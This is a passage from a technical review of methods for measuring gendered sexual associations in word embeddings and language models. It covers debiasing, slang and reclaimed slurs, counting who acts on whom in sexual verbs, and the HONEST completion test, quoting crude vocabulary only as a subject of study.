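Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender bias in word embeddings remains after debiasing. They tested the method from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, which adjusts a finished embedding, and a version of GloVe that separates out gender during training. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words from each original embedding, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then used a clustering algorithm to split the debiased vectors for these words into two groups, without using gender labels. The groups matched the words' original gender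 leanings for 92.5% of words with the first method and 85.6% with the second, compared with 50% by chance.

In another test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and had it predict the original leaning of 4,000 others. It classified 88.9% of them correctly after the first method and 96.5% after the second, compared with over 98% in the unadjusted embeddings.

Words that are close together usually stay close when the female direction is removed from their vectors. Suppose two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.50, and each extends 0.2 in the female direction. Removing that direction lowers their dot product to 0.46 and shortens both vectors slightly, so their new cosine is 0.46 / 0.96, or about 0.48. "Bra" and "petite" were among the most female words in Gonen and Goldberg's data, and a sexual word that was near them before the adjustment will usually still be near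 them afterwards.

Not all of this is prejudice, since words about clothes would form a group in any embedding. Gonen and Goldberg worry about software that learns from such groups. A program that sorts job applications could still favour men by relying on words typical of men's applications, without using "he" or "she". A test of a debiased embedding for sexual associations should therefore examine the neighbours of the sexual words as well as their closeness to gendered words. The same applies to the embeddings from which ConceptNet's developers tried to remove sexual associations.

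### Agreement with census and survey data

Evidence from outside the embedding gives association tests some support. Gonen and Goldberg note that Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) found a correlation between the gender associations of job titles and labour-force data. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* cites a similar result by Garg and colleagues (2018), in which the associations of jobs in historical texts followed the share of women in those jobs over time. In the study of name groups described earlier, crowd workers usually agreed with the program's leading associations from news.

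This is good evidence that embeddings capture something real about jobs. It does not establish the size of an association, because texts can exaggerate the imbalance between men and women in an occupation. Agreement with outside data also does not rule out an artefact. In the study of Black names, the scores predicted regional differences in racial bias, but only through the frequency of the names.

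There is no census to compare sexual words with, so the closest equivalent would be to ask people from the community that wrote the text which words they associate with women and which with men. Even a close match would not show what kind of association it is. Calado (2025), in *Some Myths About Bias*, argues that a single score is not enough to distinguish a stereotype from a slur or from a lack of information about a group, and that detecting an association does not show that it is harmful.

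### Predicting what applications do

Many researchers measure bias in embeddings because they expect it to affect software built on them. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) tested this assumption by making embeddings more or less biased, then using them in applications that work out whom a pronoun refers to or detect hate speech. WEAT scores, which measure bias in the embeddings, rarely rose and fell with the applications' bias, and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. The paper advises against using WEAT to judge software, but still calls it a good way to describe bias in human texts.

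Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that comparisons between embedding tests and applications often measured a different bias in each. For example, the embedding test might measure whether words for mathematics are closer to words for men, while the application had to interpret the pronoun in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". When they took the words for the embedding tests from the data used to test the applications, they found moderate to high correlations for interpreting pronouns, but little or none for hate speech detection.

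Results for language models are also mixed. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that a variant of WEAT correlated strongly with bias in guessing people's occupations from their biographies, but it compared only five models. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated an experiment in which an internal measure of bias had predicted a model's behaviour well. When the researchers calculated the measure on different sentences, the relationship vanished (r² = 0.025).

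Newer models can have a strong association that barely affects their decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on Chilean surnames. When asked to guess social status from a surname alone, seven models rated upper-class surnames significantly higher than common ones, by up to 62 points out of 100. All eight also rated upper-class surnames above equally unfamiliar surnames without upper-class associations, so rarity did not explain the higher ratings.

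The models then scored applications for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the name. The surname made almost no difference. Abdullah X used an equivalence test to check whether the plausible range of the effect fit inside a margin set in advance, because a non-significant result may just mean there was too little data. Five models passed with a margin of 0.10 standard deviations, and the other three showed no consistent preference for upper-class names. Claiming that women's and men's names are equally close to sexual words also requires an equivalence test.

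Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.6 to 0.8, and a correlation is hard to detect when the decisions barely vary. The contrast within single models is clearer evidence. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, had the strongest association but almost no effect on decisions.

None of these studies measured sexual associations. The closest is Katô and Miyao's, which compared how well a hate speech detector worked on tweets aimed at men and at women. Embedding scores were a poor guide to the difference. A better way to learn whether a filter misses sexual insults to women is to give it matching posts about women and men and count its mistakes on each.

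## What slang and crude usage hide from an embedding

The tests described so far count every word on a sexual word list as sexual wherever it occurs, and leave out all other words. But people use ordinary words for sex, use sexual words when they aren't talking about sex, and change the spelling of both. Some of these habits make the measured gap between women's and men's names too small, and others make it too large.

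### Several senses in one vector

"Bang" can mean a loud noise or a blow, and as slang it means to have sex. A static embedding has one vector for all of these. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out what such a vector looks like. Under a simplified model of how text arises, it is roughly the average of the vectors that the senses would have as separate words, weighted by how often each sense occurs:

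v ≈ (f₁v₁ + f₂v₂) / (f₁ + f₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are the vectors of the two senses and f₁ and f₂ their numbers of occurrences. To test this, they merged pairs of random words in Wikipedia into single made-up words and trained new vectors. With GloVe, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors was 0.91 for 1,000 pairs and 0.77 for 30,000, so the formula is a fair approximation.

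Suppose that one fifth of the occurrences of "bang" are sexual. If the two sense vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the combined vector is 0.2 times the sexual one plus 0.8 times the other, and its length is √(0.04 + 0.64), or about 0.82. Its cosine similarity is 0.97 with the ordinary sense but only 0.24 with the sexual sense. With invented cosines for names, the result is:

| | Women's names | Men's names | Gap |
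|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual sense alone | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Other senses alone | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Single vector for "bang" | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

About three quarters of the gap disappears. If the other senses were closer to men's names, at 0.20 instead of 0.10, the single vector would score as slightly male, with a gap of -0.02. Ordinary words with a sexual sense therefore usually make a test understate the difference, unless their ordinary sense leans female.

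"Chickenhead" has the same problem, though few people would think to put it on a word list. In American slang, especially in rap, it is an insult for a woman that alludes to oral sex, but in an older sense it means a fool of either sex.

Other senses of a slang term are common even in slang dictionaries. Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, searched 185,795 Urban Dictionary entries for 118 terms used in LGBT communities and found 3,184 sentences, 58% of which used the term with an unrelated meaning. "Bear", "tea" and "drag" were typical examples.

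### Swearing for emphasis

"Fuck" and "fucked" are two of the eleven words on Kulkarni and Wang's list, but a sentence like "I fucking love this song" isn't about sex. *Determination of the Internet Anonymity Influence on the Level of Aggression* (2015), a study of an anonymous Russian forum, counted 218 messages in which profanity expressed positive feelings or served some other non-aggressive purpose. The forum's users also used obscene words in place of pronouns and ordinary verbs.

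Emphatic swearing probably depends more on the tone of a conversation than on the sex of the people mentioned. If so, it shrinks the measured gap, as the ordinary senses of "bang" do, and the test understates the actual difference. It also brings names of both sexes closer to the list, which may partly explain why both scored higher in slang than in news in the 2017 study.

The error can go the other way if women's names come up more often in foul-mouthed conversations. A researcher can check for this by scoring the names against nonsexual swear words, such as "shit" and "damn". If women's names are also closer than men's to these words, part of the gap is due to tone.

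### Insults reclaimed by their targets

Some women greet their friends with "hi, bitches". Such greetings bring "bitch" closer to female words in an embedding. The association is real, but a researcher who reads it as contempt will overstate the hostility towards women. Reclaimed insults can also shrink the measured gap between the sexes, because when gay men use a slur among themselves, men's names move closer to a mixed list of insults that includes it.

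Not everyone agrees that friendly uses are harmless. Huang (2022), in *Changing Semantics of Gendered Insults in Music Lyrics*, cites sociologists who argue that "bitch" gives women only a false sense of power and helps to normalise sexism. If they are right, leaving out the friendly uses would hide part of the problem.

Reclaimed uses are also hard to identify. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three terms: "bitch", a slur for gay men, and the n-word. Between six and nine members of the targeted group labelled each set. The researchers asked them to suppose that whoever wrote the post belonged to the group, and to decide whether the use was reclaimed and of what kind.

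The annotators agreed poorly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.18 for "bitch" and lower for the other two words. They agreed somewhat more on whether a use of "bitch" was derogatory, at 0.33, but the usual standard for high agreement is 0.80. In one post, "bitches" wanted "a lemonade moment", which one annotator took as a reference to Beyoncé and another as nonsense. In other posts, the word meant a dog or was a verb for complaining.

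The annotators were few and came from networks for AI researchers, so they do not represent women or gay people in general. Still, if they could not agree, a researcher cannot expect to remove reclaimed uses without mistakes.

### Phrases, respellings and new words

Slightly more than half of the Urban Dictionary entries that Kulkarni and Wang collected were single words. Most embeddings split phrases into their parts, so "sleeps around" becomes "sleeps" and "around", neither of which is sexual on its own. Even "chickenhead" is usually written as two words or with a hyphen. If people use such phrases more about women than about men, the test understates the difference.

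Wilson, Magdy and colleagues (2020), in *Urban Dictionary Embeddings for Slang NLP Applications*, joined each phrase that has its own Urban Dictionary entry into one unit, such as "best_friend_ever". Where phrases overlapped, their program chose the longest. This increased the vocabulary from 540,000 to 830,000 units.

Altered spellings split a word's uses across several vectors. If half of the writers who call women bitches write "biatch" or "b*tch", the vector for "bitch" reflects only the other half. A word list with only the standard spelling will then usually understate the difference between the word's ties to women and to men. But if "biatch" is mostly a joke among friends, the remaining uses of "bitch" are more hostile, and its vector overstates the hostility. *Evaluating Informal-Domain Word Representations With UrbanDictionary* (2016) suggests finding variants by searching Urban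 Dictionary definitions for strings like "misspelling of", then having people check the pairs. Researchers can merge the variants before training or keep them separate to see whether their uses differ.

FastText can also build vectors from short strings of letters, which helps with many respellings but goes wrong with others. Wilson and colleagues compared the nearest neighbours of several words in different embeddings. These are some of them:

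| Word | fastText, web text | Google News | Urban Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| yeet | saay, howw, buut | no vector | yeeted, yeeting, yote |
| nmhbu | StLafayette, BlvdMetairie | no vector | wuzzap, wzup |
| giraffe | hippo, okapi | gorilla, zebra | trinko, girrhino |

The fastText embedding placed "nmhbu", short for "not much, how 'bout you?", near fragments of street addresses. It also appeared to treat "yeet", slang for throwing something, as a misspelling of "yet". The embedding trained on Urban Dictionary did better on both words, but its neighbours for "giraffe" are joke animals whose entries had very few votes.

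A new sexual insult may have no vector, in which case it drops out of the test. If the insult is aimed mainly at women, the test then understates the gap between women and men. If the insult has a vector based on only a handful of sentences, the test may understate or overstate the gap, although in GloVe rare words tend to score as female, which exaggerates it.

### Urban Dictionary as a source

Little is known about who writes Urban Dictionary. Nguyen and colleagues found that most contributors had written a single entry, while a few had written more than 1,000. Kulkarni and Wang cite web-traffic data showing that people aged 18 to 34 are overrepresented among the site's users, but most users presumably only read entries. Denitto and Savoldi note that the site has no reliable information about authors, so researchers can't tell how many are men.

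Many Urban Dictionary entries do not record real usage. One defines "coffee" as a person who is coughed upon. According to *SlangSD* (2016), the most popular definition of "LoL" was a joke that it was short for Laurence. Nguyen and colleagues compared Urban Dictionary with Wiktionary, which requires evidence that people use a word. They found only 7% of Urban Dictionary's headwords in Wiktionary, but 26% of those with at least two entries. Some of the words missing from Wiktionary are genuine slang, such as "loml" for "love of my life". Requiring several entries per word is therefore a sensible filter, but requiring a match in Wiktionary would remove much of the slang.

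The part of an entry that goes into the embedding also matters. A definition often has to specify a sex, for instance by explaining an insult as "a girl who sleeps around". This places "girl" next to the insult even if speakers rarely use the two together, so an embedding that includes definitions will tend to overstate the association. Kulkarni and Wang used only the example sentences, while Wilson and colleagues used headwords, definitions, examples and tags. The examples are better for testing how people talk, although contributors made them up.

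The embedding by Wilson and colleagues nevertheless performs surprisingly well for its size. They trained it on about 200 million words, compared with 100 billion for the Google News embedding. On a standard set of 353 word pairs, its similarity scores correlated with human ratings at 0.74, compared with 0.70 for Google News. They did not test it for gender or sexual associations.

### Forums and song lyrics

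Forum slang comes from real conversation, but its meaning can vary from one forum to another. On the Russian forum, "schoolboy" was an insult. To account for such differences, *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), a study of how slang spreads on Reddit, used a separate glossary for each forum. It then used a language model to classify whether a term in a comment had its slang meaning. The same approach would suit sexual slang if someone checks a sample of the model's classifications by hand.

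Song lyrics have other drawbacks. A singer may be playing a character, and a chorus repeats the same use of a word many times. Huang studied how the meaning of "bitch" changed in lyrics from 1970 to 2016, and concluded that male and female artists had come to use it in more similar ways.

The evidence for this is too weak. Only seven songs from the 1980s contained the word, and Huang interpreted each group of uses from a single representative song. The groups also barely separated male from female artists to begin with. On a scale from 0 to 1, their separation score was 0.07 in the 1990s and fell to 0.01 in the 2010s.

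Of these sources, forum comments are probably the best evidence of how people talk about men and women. Urban Dictionary is more useful for finding words to look for.

### What contextual vectors repair

A language model's contextual vectors differ from sentence to sentence, which keeps the senses of "bang" separate. A researcher can sort the occurrences by sense and score only the sexual ones. In the worked case, this would recover the full gap of 0.30. The same method can separate emphatic swearing from sexual swearing.

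Researchers sometimes compare a language model with a static embedding by averaging a word's contextual vectors over many sentences. This mixes the word's senses together again. If four fifths of those sentences use "bang" in its ordinary sense, the average mostly reflects that sense and obscures the sexual one, as the static vector does.

Contextual vectors also cannot capture information that is missing from the text. "Love you, bitch" has the same vector whether a close friend or a hostile stranger wrote it. Chance and colleagues asked their annotators whether they would want a post reported as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the targeted group and then if not. For some posts, the answer depended on the author. If a new word was rare in a model's training data, the word's vector can capture its meaning only when the rest of the sentence makes that meaning clear.

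### How well language models understand slang

Recent studies find that language models handle much slang correctly, but not reliably. *Far Out* (2026) tested models on Australian and Indian slang. The models' average accuracy reached 0.8 when they could choose from several options, but they were worse at producing a suitable term themselves. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) compared slang written by GPT-4o and Llama 3 with human slang from the Online Slang Dictionary and found systematic differences.

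Telling reclaimed from hostile use is harder. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general language models and four moderation systems on the 300 posts described above. It measured their agreement with the annotators' majority vote using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Over all three words, the scores ranged from -0.10 to 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only after definitions were added to the prompt.

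Telling a system to allow reclaimed language can also make it more lenient toward hostile posts. When Chance and Chang gave Google's ShieldGemma this instruction, its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for hostile ones.

These scores probably make the systems look worse than they are. The annotators often disagreed, so the majority vote is an unreliable standard. Some systems could only mark a post as unsafe, which the study counted as calling it derogatory. One of them, WildGuard, was built mainly to check conversations with chatbots, and flagged every reclaimed post. The models also date from about 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

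Agreement was highest for "bitch", so a researcher who used one of these models to remove reclaimed insults before a test would probably remove them more accurately for women than for gay men. Any friendly slurs the model missed would still raise men's scores and shrink the gap.

### Training text without obscene words

Developers sometimes clean web text by removing every page that contains a word from a list of obscene terms. This changes what a test can find, even for words that are not on the list. In the earlier example, 20 of every 100 uses of "bang" were sexual. If 15 of those 20 are on pages with a listed word, but only 5 of the other 80 are, the filter leaves 80 uses, of which 5 (about 6%) are sexual. With the same cosines as before, the gap for "bang" falls from 0.07 to 0.02, even though people still write about women in the same way.

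The listed words may disappear from the vocabulary. The embedding then has no vector for them, which doesn't show that they are equally close to men and women. Words missing from the list, including many respellings, stay in the text and can skew the result. If the list covers most sexual insults for women but few for men, the remaining text may link sexual insults mainly to men.

Such a filter also removes friendly uses and pages that quote an insult to object to it. Selecting text by hand shifts the balance away from insults. Denitto and Savoldi set aside the sentences with unrelated meanings, then removed 327 of the remaining 1,351 (24%) as harmful or vulgar. That was reasonable for a collection meant to test definitions, but a model trained only on the rest would learn almost nothing about how people use the same terms as insults.

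Anyone with access to the training text should therefore count how often each sexual word appears in it before running a test, and report the words that are missing or very rare. Those without access can ask a language model to explain what each word means in several example sentences. If the model can't explain an insult, a weak association between that insult and women is no evidence that the model is unbiased.

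## Testing who acts and who is acted upon

Two widely cited papers marked "Jane fucked John" as unacceptable English. The linguist James McCawley published one in 1971 under the name Quang Phuc Dong, and the philosopher Robert Baker published the other in 1975. Both held that crude verbs for sex take a man as their subject and a woman as their object, so "John fucked Jane" sounds normal.

Many verbs for sex also mean to cheat or harm someone, as in "the bank screwed me", and the victim then takes the grammatical position that the woman has in the sexual sense. Baker inferred that English speakers think of the woman's role in sex as that of someone being harmed. Hobbs reaches a similar view in *Fuck as a metaphor for male sexual aggression* (2013) and uses it to explain why "fuck you" is so offensive.

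McCawley's own work poses a difficulty for that explanation. He argued that the word in "fuck you" is not the sexual verb, as Grammarphobia's *A lesson in pornolinguistics* (2017) explains. Phrases such as "on the sofa" or "tomorrow afternoon" can modify the sexual verb but not the curse. Such an insult therefore need not describe a sexual act, though McCawley guessed that it came from the sexual verb. The objection does not affect Baker's argument about "screwed", because "screwed" takes adverbs like any other verb ("the bank screwed me last year").

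Horn (2008), in *Who's diddling and how?*, thinks the two authors reported the usage of their time correctly, but that "Jane fucked John" sounded odd because it clashed with what listeners expected of men and women, not because it broke a rule of grammar. Some languages may have a stricter rule. Kimenyi, in *Why is it that women in Rwanda cannot marry?*, describes many Kinyarwanda verbs for sex or marriage that do not allow a woman as subject. If Horn is right about English, the restriction could disappear as soon as expectations changed, and it seems to have done so, since his students smile at the old judgments when he presents them in class.

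The step from language to thought is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Philosophy of Language* (2004) discusses a much stronger claim than Baker's, that men control thought through language. One objection is that feminists have pointed out where language obscures women's experience, which they could hardly have done if language controlled their thinking. Baker, too, made his criticism in English. In an interview, The Isis' *To Penetrate or to Envelop?*, the linguist Deborah Cameron doubts that any single phrase has an immediate effect, but thinks that the accumulated metaphors reveal something about how people conceive of sex.

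### Why cosine similarity cannot show roles

Cosine similarity can't test Baker and McCawley's claim because skip-gram ignores the order of nearby words. A verb like "seduced" ends up about equally close to words for men and women, regardless of who seduces whom.

Pronouns do give some information about who acts, because "he" and "him" have separate vectors. "Seduce" occurs with "he" and "her" when men do the seducing, and with "she" and "him" when women do. But gendered word lists usually include all these forms, and averaging over them removes the difference. Scoring each pronoun separately would help only a little, since "her" is also the possessive in "He took her coat", and names have the same form as subject and object.

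### Counting subjects and objects

A direct test counts who does what to whom:

1. Find every use of the verb and discard those that are not about sex, such as curses.
2. Run a parser, a program that labels the grammatical relations in a sentence, to find each verb's subject and object.
3. Reverse the roles in passive sentences. In "Anna was seduced by Mark", Anna is the grammatical subject, but Mark is the one who acts.
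4. Record the sex of each person. Sentences like "they had sex" need a class of their own, because neither person acts on the other.
5. Repeat the count for neutral verbs, in case men are simply the subjects of most verbs in the text.

Jensen, in *Representations of Intercourse in American Literature*, did part of this for "fuck" in American fiction, using a collection of about 208 million words that includes novels, plays and film scripts. After removing curses and other uses that did not refer to intercourse, Jensen had 331 cases in which someone acts on someone or something else. The person acted upon was a woman in 221 of them and a man in 91. (The rest involved animals, things or people of unknown sex.)

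The figures by decade also bear on whether usage has changed:

| Decade | Women acted upon | Men acted upon | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 11 | 1 | 8% |
| 1960s | 23 | 2 | 8% |
| 1970s | 53 | 23 | 30% |
| 1980s | 43 | 15 | 26% |
| 1990s | 45 | 29 | 39% |
| 2000s | 46 | 21 | 31% |

Jensen sees stagnation here because women outnumber men as objects in every decade. That fits the years since 1970, but the men's share was much lower before then. Male objects were rare in fiction from the 1960s, when McCawley wrote his paper, and fairly common in fiction from the 1970s, when Baker published his. However, the early numbers are small, and those for the 1930s come mostly from a single novel. Jensen also did not count subjects, so some of the later male objects may be the partners of other men. If so, the increase partly reflects more gay characters rather than more women in the active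 role.

Jensen also did not count any neutral verbs for comparison. Lischinsky (2017) counted such verbs in *Doing the naughty or having it done to you?*, a study of the 300 highest-rated short stories on the erotic fiction site Literotica, about 5.4 million words in total, excluding its gay male and lesbian categories. A program tagged the grammar, and Lischinsky then classified the uses of "fuck", "have sex" and "make love" by who acted on whom. A man acted on a woman in 2,280 of 4,254 cases (54%). Where one person acted on another, men had the active role almost twice as often as women.

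Who was presented as acting varied with the wording, roughly as Baker and McCawley would have predicted. Writers presented "make love" as a joint activity almost as often as something one person did to another. They presented "fuck" as a joint activity much less often, and usually with a man acting. Sentences with "have sex" also mostly had one person as the grammatical subject, but that person was more often a woman.

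For comparison, Lischinsky counted the subjects of "pull", "kiss", "move" and "leave". Women were the subjects of all four verbs more often than men, so a general habit of writing about active men can't explain the result for sexual verbs. "Kiss" is the best comparison, because "move" and "leave" often have no person as object. Even so, the stories are fantasies and may not reflect what their writers believe about sex. Lischinsky suggests that some readers may enjoy a passive heroine as a rest from having to take the initiative.

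Passive sentences can change the result completely, as the titles of pornographic videos show. Mach (2022), in *Smitten by the Written*, collected 16,979 titles from among the most viewed videos on Pornhub and examined those that used "fuck" as a verb. Women were acted upon in 1,495 titles and men in 457. Leaving out three titles that fell into both groups, Mach's figures divide as follows:

| Form of the verb | Women acted upon | Men acted upon |
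|---|---|---|
| Passive ("gets fucked") | 1,064 | 16 |
| Active | 428 | 438 |

A program that counted only the objects of active verbs would find no difference between men and women, because the entire gap comes from passives, where the woman is the grammatical subject. If the program also treated every grammatical subject as the one acting, its results would show women usually in the active role.

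Part of the gap may arise because the titles are mainly about women. When the verb had a subject but no object, the subject was a woman in 279 titles and a man in two. A passive verb lets a title begin with the woman even when the man acts. But this can't be the whole explanation, because an active sentence can begin with her too. If most of the 438 men in the active row are the objects of women, then women who are subjects are still described as acted upon more than twice as often as acting on a man. Mach also considers the possibility that the titles just describe the mechanics of sex.

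Instead of choosing a verb in advance, researchers can start from men and women and collect the words that go with them. *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (2019) does this for adjectives and verbs. It took the 200 words that differed most between the sexes in each class of sentiment, such as positive or negative, and sorted them by meaning. Adjectives for women concerned the body and emotions more often than those for men. Verbs for women also concerned the body more often, but verbs showed fewer significant differences overall. These results show what the words are about but not yet who acts on whom, since "she danced" and "he touched her" both concern the body, though the woman acts only in the first.

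Grammatical role is also different from control. In "She ordered him to undress her", he does the undressing, but she decides what happens. BERTAgent, a program that scores text for agency, measures something closer to control. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) define agency as the capacity to pursue goals and to plan how to achieve them. The program gives a whole sentence one score, which doesn't show whose agency is being measured. Aghababaei and colleagues break the score down by word, which helps, but a researcher would still need a parser to connect "ordered" with "she".

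### Who "feels sexy"

Sexual roles include being desired as well as acting or being acted upon. In *Scientists tracked a two-word phrase across millions of books*, Dolan (2026) reports a study of the phrase "feel sexy" by Anthony Bogaert, Jessie Hernder and Jessica Johnson. They were interested in how far people's sexual feelings depend on seeing themselves as desirable to someone else, and expected this dependence to be more prominent in descriptions of women.

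The researchers searched more than five million English-language books from 1800 to 2022 in the Google Books database for forms of "feel sexy" combined with male and female words, such as "she felt sexy" and "him feel sexy". They kept the 28 phrases that appeared in at least 40 books, and 25 of these referred to women. This count slightly exaggerates the variety, because "She felt sexy" and "she felt sexy" count as two phrases. Frequency is more informative, and where a phrase had both a male and a female version, the female one was about ten times as common. The phrases first appeared in the late 1970s and spread quickly after the 1990s.

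The gap is specific to feeling sexy. Books did not use "feel" in general more often about women than about men, and phrases like "she is sexy" were only slightly, and not significantly, more common than ones like "he is sexy".

Women wrote 89% of the books in a sample of 100 containing "her feel sexy", so male authors do not account for the result. Heterosexual romance novels made up 64% of the sample, so the result may reflect romance fiction more than how people talk. The database also gives an obscure novel the same weight as a bestseller, so it does not measure what people read.

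A program that counted every grammatical subject as active would also get "she felt sexy" wrong, because the woman is the subject but does nothing to anyone. In "he made her feel sexy", the man does act, although the feeling is hers.

### Comparing two sentences in a language model

With a language model, one can measure roles without collecting any text. Multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each word in turn yields the probability of a sentence. A researcher compares "He [verb] her" with "She [verb] him", first for a sexual verb and then for a neutral one such as "met". The score is

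log P(He [verb] her) − log P(She [verb] him),

where log is the natural logarithm. Jensen, Lischinsky and Mach counted roles in human writing and did not test language models, so the figures here are invented:

| Part of the score | Sexual verb | "met" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He" or "She" as the first word | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| The verb after that subject | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "her" or "him" after that verb | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
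| **Total** | **1.8** | **0.6** | **1.2** |

A log ratio of 1.8 means that the model gives "He [verb] her" about 6 times the probability of the reverse. Some of that difference is unrelated to the verb's sexual meaning, because the male subject is also about 1.8 times as probable with "met", which is a log ratio of about 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 from 1.8 leaves 1.2, or a factor of about 3.3. The first row always cancels, since the probability of the first word doesn't depend on the verb that follows.

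The third row can be misleading because "her" after "He met" may be the start of "her brother", while "him" can't be a possessive. This inflates the probability of "her", probably more after "met" than after a sexual verb. The neutral score would then be too high, and subtracting it would hide part of the real difference. Including the full stop in the sentence solves the problem, because "her" can then only be the object. Another solution is to use many pairs of names, such as "John met Jane" and "Jane met John".

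One neutral verb is also a weak basis for comparison. A score of 1.8 is unusual if 20 verbs such as "helped", "called" and "kissed" score between 0.2 and 1.0, but not if some of them score 2.0. Same-sex sentences can show where a difference comes from, because "He [verb] him" and "She [verb] him" differ only in the subject, while "He [verb] her" and "He [verb] him" differ only in the object. Mach's titles suggest testing passives too, such as "She got [verb]" and "He got [verb]", since a model might show little difference in active sentences and a large one in these.

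The same method could help to settle whether a model treats the female subject as a grammatical error or just as unusual. "He met she" is a real grammatical error, so its probability is a useful comparison. Suppose the model gives it a probability 1,000 times lower than "He met her", but gives "She [verb] him" a probability only 3.3 times lower than "He [verb] her" after the correction for "met". The model would then have learned something like Horn's view, that the sentence is grammatical but less expected, rather than the rule McCawley and Baker proposed.

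A factor of 3.3 could also match the imbalance in the training text. If that text describes men acting on women 3.3 times as often as the reverse, after the same correction, the model has reproduced the imbalance, but if the factor in the text is only 2, the model has exaggerated it. Checking this requires the training text or a good sample of it. The test itself requires the model's probabilities, which outsiders often can't get for commercial chat models.

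## Testing language models by what they write

A completion test needs only the text that a model produces, not its probabilities. In the simplest version, the tester counts how often the model ends a sentence about a man or a woman with a word from a list.

### Hurtful completions in 2021

HONEST, which Nozza and colleagues published in 2021, applies this idea to insults. The models they tested are now history, but later studies still use the method:

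1. Take 28 words for people, 14 male and 14 female, such as "woman" and "boys".
2. Combine each with 15 sentence openings, such as "works as" and "dreams of being a". This gives 420 unfinished sentences in each of six languages.
3. Have a model complete every sentence, and keep its K most likely completions.
4. Look up the completions in HurtLex and record the category of each match.

Most of the models were versions of BERT, a 2018 design that fills a gap in a sentence with a single word. The rest were versions of GPT-2, which continues a sentence and can add several words. A GPT-2 completion counts as hurtful if at least one of its words is in HurtLex. The overall score is

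HONEST = hurtful completions / (number of sentences × K).

Here is an invented example with two sentences and K = 5:

| Sentence | Completions | Hurtful |
|---|---|---|
| The woman is known as a ... | mother, whore, teacher, prostitute, singer | 2 |
| The man is known as a ... | thief, leader, soldier, father, doctor | 1 |

The score is 3 / (2 × 5), or 0.30. If "idiot" replaced "doctor", both sentences would have two hurtful completions, although only the woman's would be sexual. A test of sexual association therefore needs the results by category. These are some of the percentages that Nozza and colleagues report for K = 20:

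| Category and model | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Prostitution, English BERT models | 5.51 | 1.13 |
| Prostitution, French GPT-2 | 17.43 | 3.36 |
| Female genitalia, English BERT models | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Female genitalia, Italian GPT-2 | 24.86 | 3.36 |
| Homosexuality, French GPT-2 | 4.50 | 15.71 |
| Homosexuality, English BERT models | 0.96 | 0.54 |

Prostitution words were about five times as common for women as for men in both the English BERT models and French GPT-2, although the French model produced far more of them. Words for homosexuality were more common for men on average, at 3.6% compared with 1.2% for women, but nearly three quarters of the total for men came from French and Italian GPT-2. In English, these words were slightly more common for women.

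### Where the 9% comes from

The paper's best-known result is that completions for women refer to promiscuity 9% of the time. This is an average over ten sets of results, six from BERT models (one per language) and four from GPT-2. On average, 8.7% of completions for women are prostitution words and 9.0% are words for female genitalia. Nozza and colleagues count both categories as references to promiscuity, so 9% is the approximate rate for each category alone. The combined rate would be between 9% and 18%, depending on how many completions fall into both. The paper's conclusion rounds the 9% to 10%.

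The figures to use for English in the prostitution category are 5.5% for BERT and 9.4% for GPT-2, but they may not be shares of all completions. For the English BERT models, the category percentages add up to 19.5% for women and 16.5% for men, while the overall scores of the same five models average about 4%. A word can belong to more than one category, but that could hardly explain a fourfold difference. The two sets of figures are probably percentages of different totals, which the paper does not explain. The comparison between women and men is more reliable than the percentages themselves, provided that both are based on the same total.

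### What word matching gets wrong

Matching words against a lexicon ignores what the sentence says about the person. If a model writes "The man is known as a friend of prostitutes", the match adds to the men's score, though the sentence doesn't call him a prostitute. A woman who "works as a lawyer for prostitutes" likewise adds to the women's score. The count also misses sexual roles, because it doesn't record who does what to whom.

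Word matching also misses stereotypes that contain no hurtful word, such as "The woman likes to cry", an English completion in the 2021 study. It would not catch a completion about a woman who likes to be watched either, since "watched" is not an insult.

Longer completions are more likely to contain a word from the lexicon. If each word has an independent 2% chance of being in the lexicon, a one-word completion matches 2% of the time and a ten-word completion about 18% of the time. Scores are therefore comparable only between models that write about the same amount, and the difference in length may be much of the reason GPT-2 scored higher than BERT.

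The sentence openings can also favour one kind of insult. An occupation such as "prostitute" fits after "works as a", but "womanizer", the nearest male insult, does not, so it is less likely to appear. A fairer set would include openings that fit both words, such as "has a reputation as a".

HONEST has since become a standard tool, but a careless user can easily change what it measures by choosing a different lexicon. The software package *FairLangProc* (2025) includes HONEST and demonstrates it with a lexicon of six words: fool, bitch, stupid, incompetent, idiot and dumb. Five of the six are insults about intelligence or ability, so a score based on that list would reveal little about sex.

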